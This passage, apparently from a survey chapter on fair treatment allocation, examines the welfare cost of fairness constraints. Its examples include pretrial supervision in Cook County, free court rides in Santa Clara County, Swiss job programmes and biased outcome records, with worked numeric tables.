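In the encouragement problem described earlier, an agency can only recommend a treatment. Zhou tested the approach on data from Cook County, Illinois, about recommendations to judges on supervised release, which here means release before trial with electronic monitoring. Zhou measured unfairness as the difference between groups in the share of defendants whom judges actually put under supervision. Supervision is a burden, so the fairness limit should help the group with the higher rate.

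Zhou assigned a cost of 100 to each defendant who failed to appear in court and 20 to each supervised defendant. At these costs, supervision is worthwhile only if it lowers a defendant's chance of missing court by more than 20 percentage points. The policies compared a score with a threshold that depended on the penalty weight λ. The score was built from the estimated effect of supervision and the judge's estimated response to a recommendation.

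The results appear only as plots. For race, the average cost per defendant stayed between roughly 17.1 and 17.3 across the range of λ. A difference of 0.2 amounts to two more missed court dates per 1,000 defendants. Within that range, Zhou found policies that supervised far fewer nonwhite defendants and only slightly more white ones. Zhou had much less room to reduce the difference between men and women.

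These results are a weak basis for estimating the cost of fairness in pretrial supervision. Zhou set the costs arbitrarily and gave no standard errors. The public data do not distinguish between intensities of supervision. The unconfoundedness assumption is also probably false, because judges know things that the data omit. For these reasons, Zhou called the analysis exploratory.

A later revision of the paper, *Mind the Gap* (Zhou, 2023), reports that small changes to simple scorecards can more than halve the current disparities in supervision with comparatively little loss of value. It also replaces the relaxed constraint in the two-stage method with a tightened one and scales the margin with the standard deviation instead of the variance.

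The revision adds a case study of reminders to renew food benefits. Targeting the reminders without regard to fairness produced large differences in who kept their benefits, because among nonwhite recipients, the people who would benefit most were less likely to respond. Zhou therefore recommends first finding out whether a disparity comes from the treatment's effect or from people's response to it. If the cause is response, a clearer letter or help with the paperwork might reduce the disparity without taking reminders away from anyone. The cost of fairness is always calculated for a fixed list of treatments, and adding a better treatment can lower it.

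### Is the trade-off negligible?

Some researchers think the trade-off hardly matters in practice. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied predictive models for allocating limited resources in several areas of public policy. They found that the loss of accuracy from fairness was negligible across policy areas, amounts of resources, time periods and relative sizes of the protected groups. They had found the same in earlier work on social services to keep people out of jail in Los Angeles.

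The finding is plausible because the theory predicts small losses for moderate limits. In the uniform example with places for 30% of people, halving the gap in treatment rates lowers welfare by about 1%, and closing it lowers welfare by about 5%.

Losses this small are also hard to detect. Suppose an agency has 500 places and a fairness constraint makes it replace 50 of the people it would have chosen. If 55% of those 50 needed help, compared with 45% of their replacements, the agency makes five fewer correct choices. The standard error of that difference is also about five. A study of this size would often find no trade-off even though one exists, so a negligible estimate without a confidence interval is not evidence of a negligible loss.

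A measured trade-off can also be small for reasons that would not carry over to other programmes, such as a loose fairness limit. In the Adult data, tightening the limit from 0.14 to 0.12 lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, but a study that tested only those limits would provide little evidence about the effect of requiring parity.

The unconstrained model used as a baseline may be poor, which can hide the cost of fairness. In the Swiss data, Bearth and colleagues also tried a flexible policy that gives each person the programme with the highest predicted outcome. It achieved 18.174 months, or 18.152 after a fairness adjustment to the predictions that reduced V from 0.097 to 0.028. Even the adjusted policy did better than the unfair tree, which achieved 17.909 months. All of this improvement came from the better policy class, since the adjustment itself lowered the outcome by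 0.022 months. An agency that replaced the tree with the fair flexible policy would see both fairness and employment improve, and might wrongly conclude that fairness had no cost.

Many different policies may also achieve close to the maximum welfare. This seems to be the main explanation for the Swiss trees, since a computer course was close to the best choice for almost everyone. A fairness constraint then lowers welfare only slightly in absolute terms, but giving up on targeting altogether would also lower it only slightly.

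Later results don't support a general rule. The Swiss study's findings on absolute losses are consistent with those of Rodolfa and colleagues, and in the student-awards data the loss from double fairness was about one percentage point. But in the COMPAS data, strict limits on estimated effects raised the estimated rearrest rate by about a quarter. Some losses come from guarding against violations rather than from fairness itself, as in Sun's Medicaid exercise, where a safety margin used up 60% of the gain.

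### Limits that hurt the people they should protect

A more basic objection is that parity may be the wrong goal even when it reduces a policy's benefits only slightly. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2024) considers a programme that gives people free rides to court. Missing a court date can lead to arrest and weeks in jail. The paper uses 65,193 court dates from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, and assumes that anyone given a ride would appear. If an annual budget of $50,000 went to the people for whom rides have the largest effect per dollar, the programme would spend $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse and their rides cost more.

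Equal spending would reduce the total number of rides. Suppose 200 clients live near the court and 200 live far away. A ride costs $10 for the first group and $20 for the second, the budget is $1,000, and each ride raises the chance of appearing from 75% to 100%.

| Rule | Rides, near and far | Extra appearances, near and far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most appearances | 100, 0 | 25, 0 | 25 |
| Equal spending | 50, 25 | 12.5, 6.25 | 18.75 |
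| Equal number of rides | 33, 33 | 8.3, 8.3 | 16.7 |

Equal spending reduces the number of extra appearances by a quarter, and equal numbers of rides reduce it by a third. These losses are serious if a missed appearance can lead to jail. But clients who live far away are better off under either rule, so in this version of the example, the rules help the group they should protect at the expense of other clients.

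The second kind of harm occurs when the disadvantaged group needs more than an equal share. If a ride raises the chance of appearing by 5 percentage points for people who live nearby and by 25 for people who live far away, the best policy spends the whole budget on the far group and gains 12.5 appearances there. Equal spending cuts that gain to 6.25. A one-sided limit that only stops the far group from receiving less would avoid the harm that a limit on the absolute difference causes.

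Other fairness rules can backfire in similar ways. In an earlier version of their paper, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that criminal risk assessments that ignore gender overestimate the risk that women will reoffend, which can lead courts to detain more women. Bearth and colleagues warn against requiring equal shares of native speakers and foreigners on courses in the local language, because the courses would be pointless for native speakers and would keep them out of work for longer.

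Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also cite a 2022 proof by Hamed Nilforoshan and colleagues that common causal definitions of fairness lead to Pareto-dominated policies. Causal definitions restrict how group membership may influence a decision. For example, one requires that the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. A policy is "dominated" here if everyone who values both good outcomes and the inclusion of the disadvantaged group would prefer the same alternative.

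Suppose a policy treats one member of a group and leaves out another member of the same group who would benefit more. Swapping the two raises welfare without changing either group's treatment rate. Any policy that can be improved this way is dominated, so an undominated policy must use a single cut-off on benefit within each group. A fairness definition that rules out all such cut-off policies leaves only dominated ones.

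The argument applies to most group-blind policies, which cannot set a separate cut-off for each group. It does not apply to a treatment-rate limit when the policy may use group membership, because the best policy then sets such cut-offs.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose asking people how they would trade one goal against another and then maximizing the resulting utility. They asked 297 American adults to choose among five ways of dividing a ride budget between Black and white clients in a hypothetical city where Black clients lived farther from court. A large majority were willing to accept fewer court appearances to spend more on Black clients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues take the wide variation in preferences within both political parties as evidence against universal fairness rules.

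On average, though, both Democrats and Republicans preferred roughly equal spending, so a parity rule would have matched the average preference fairly closely. The proposed utility also includes a penalty on the absolute difference in spending, which usually leads to the same policy as some limit δ. The substantive disagreement is over whether to choose the policy before or after seeing what must be given up for parity.

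### Legal duties and unmeasured benefits

One reply is that equal treatment may be a legal duty, not a preference to be traded off. Bearth and colleagues cite the equality article of the Swiss constitution, and the Swiss agency that oversees the job programmes promotes equal opportunities regardless of gender and nationality. If equal treatment is a legal duty, the agency can use a measured cost to see what compliance requires, but not to justify opting out. However, a duty not to discriminate may not require equal treatment rates. It may even forbid the group-specific cut-offs that keep the cost of equal rates low, in which case the relevant cost is the higher one for group-blind policies.

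Unfair policies can also fail for political or legal reasons. In Austria, the data protection authority stopped a tool for profiling jobseekers that gave women and non-citizens lower scores. According to Zhou, a court later overturned that decision, but by then the data were gone. If fairness reduces a programme's gain by 1%, lowering the chance of cancellation by about one percentage point offsets the loss.

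Measured welfare usually covers a single outcome. The Swiss study counts months in work but leaves out wages, job quality and trust in the employment office. The supervised-release study gives supervision a fixed cost, although it may be a heavier burden in neighbourhoods that the police already watch closely. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues allow a ride to court to have value even if the person would have appeared anyway. If such benefits matter more for the less-treated group, the true cost of fairness is lower than the measured one.

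This reply is strong when the measured cost is small. In the Swiss case, the unmeasured benefits of fairness need only be worth more than a day of work per person. The reply is much weaker for large costs, such as those in the COMPAS data, because anyone can justify any policy by appealing to unmeasured benefits. Some costs may also go unmeasured. Bearth and colleagues found that the affected jobseekers were mostly people with low earnings, for whom losing a month of work may matter more than the average cost reflects.

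### Biased outcome records

The recorded outcome may be biased. Arrest records, for example, depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. How such bias affects a measured cost of fairness depends on the form of the bias.

An error that adds the same amount to the recorded outcome with and without treatment cancels out of the treatment effect but not out of a prediction. A rule that ranks people by predicted risk is therefore more exposed to such errors than one that ranks them by estimated effect. Errors that depend on the treatment do not cancel in either case. For instance, if monitoring makes the authorities more likely to notice a violation, the data will understate the benefit of monitoring.

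The uniform example shows how the measured cost of equal treatment rates can be too high or too low. In the table, only group 0 changes. The records for group 1 are always accurate, with effects spread evenly from −0.4 to 0.6.

| True effects in group 0 | Recorded effects in group 0 | Measured cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to 0.4 | −0.6 to 0.4 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| −0.4 to 0.6 | −0.6 to 0.4 | 0.0050 | 0 |
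| −0.6 to 0.4 | −0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.0050 |
| −0.6 to 0.4 | −0.3 to 0.2 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 |

In the second row, the data understate every effect in group 0 by 0.2, so two identical groups look different. The fairness limit corrects part of this error. Without the limit, a learner that does not correct the data treats only 40% of group 0, and true average welfare is 0.170. With equal treatment rates, it rises to 0.175. The analyst therefore reports a cost of fairness of 0.005, when the limit actually raises welfare by 0.005.

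The third row shows the opposite error. The groups look equal in the records, so parity appears to have no cost when it does have one. In the last row, the records capture only half of each effect in group 0, as might happen if half of the successes went unrecorded. The records then understate the harm of extending treatment to people in group 0 whom it hurts, and the measured cost is a third too low.

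In the second case, an analyst could ask how the cost changes if only part of the recorded difference is false. When the data understate group 0's effects by b, the true gap in treatment rates is 0.2 − b and the true cost of closing it is

(0.2 − b)²/8.

If half of the recorded difference comes from biased records, so that b = 0.1, the true cost is a quarter of the measured cost. Researchers cannot estimate b from the same records, however many they have. They need another source, such as surveys of crime victims to check arrest data, or medical examinations to check health spending as a measure of need.

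Biased labels also complicate the Adult result, where accuracy means agreement with people's recorded incomes. If employers paid women less for the same work, the records are still accurate about income, which may be what a lender needs to know, but they are a biased measure of skill. If an employer wants to assess skill, some of the additional "errors" behind the 1.7-point loss could be correct judgments.
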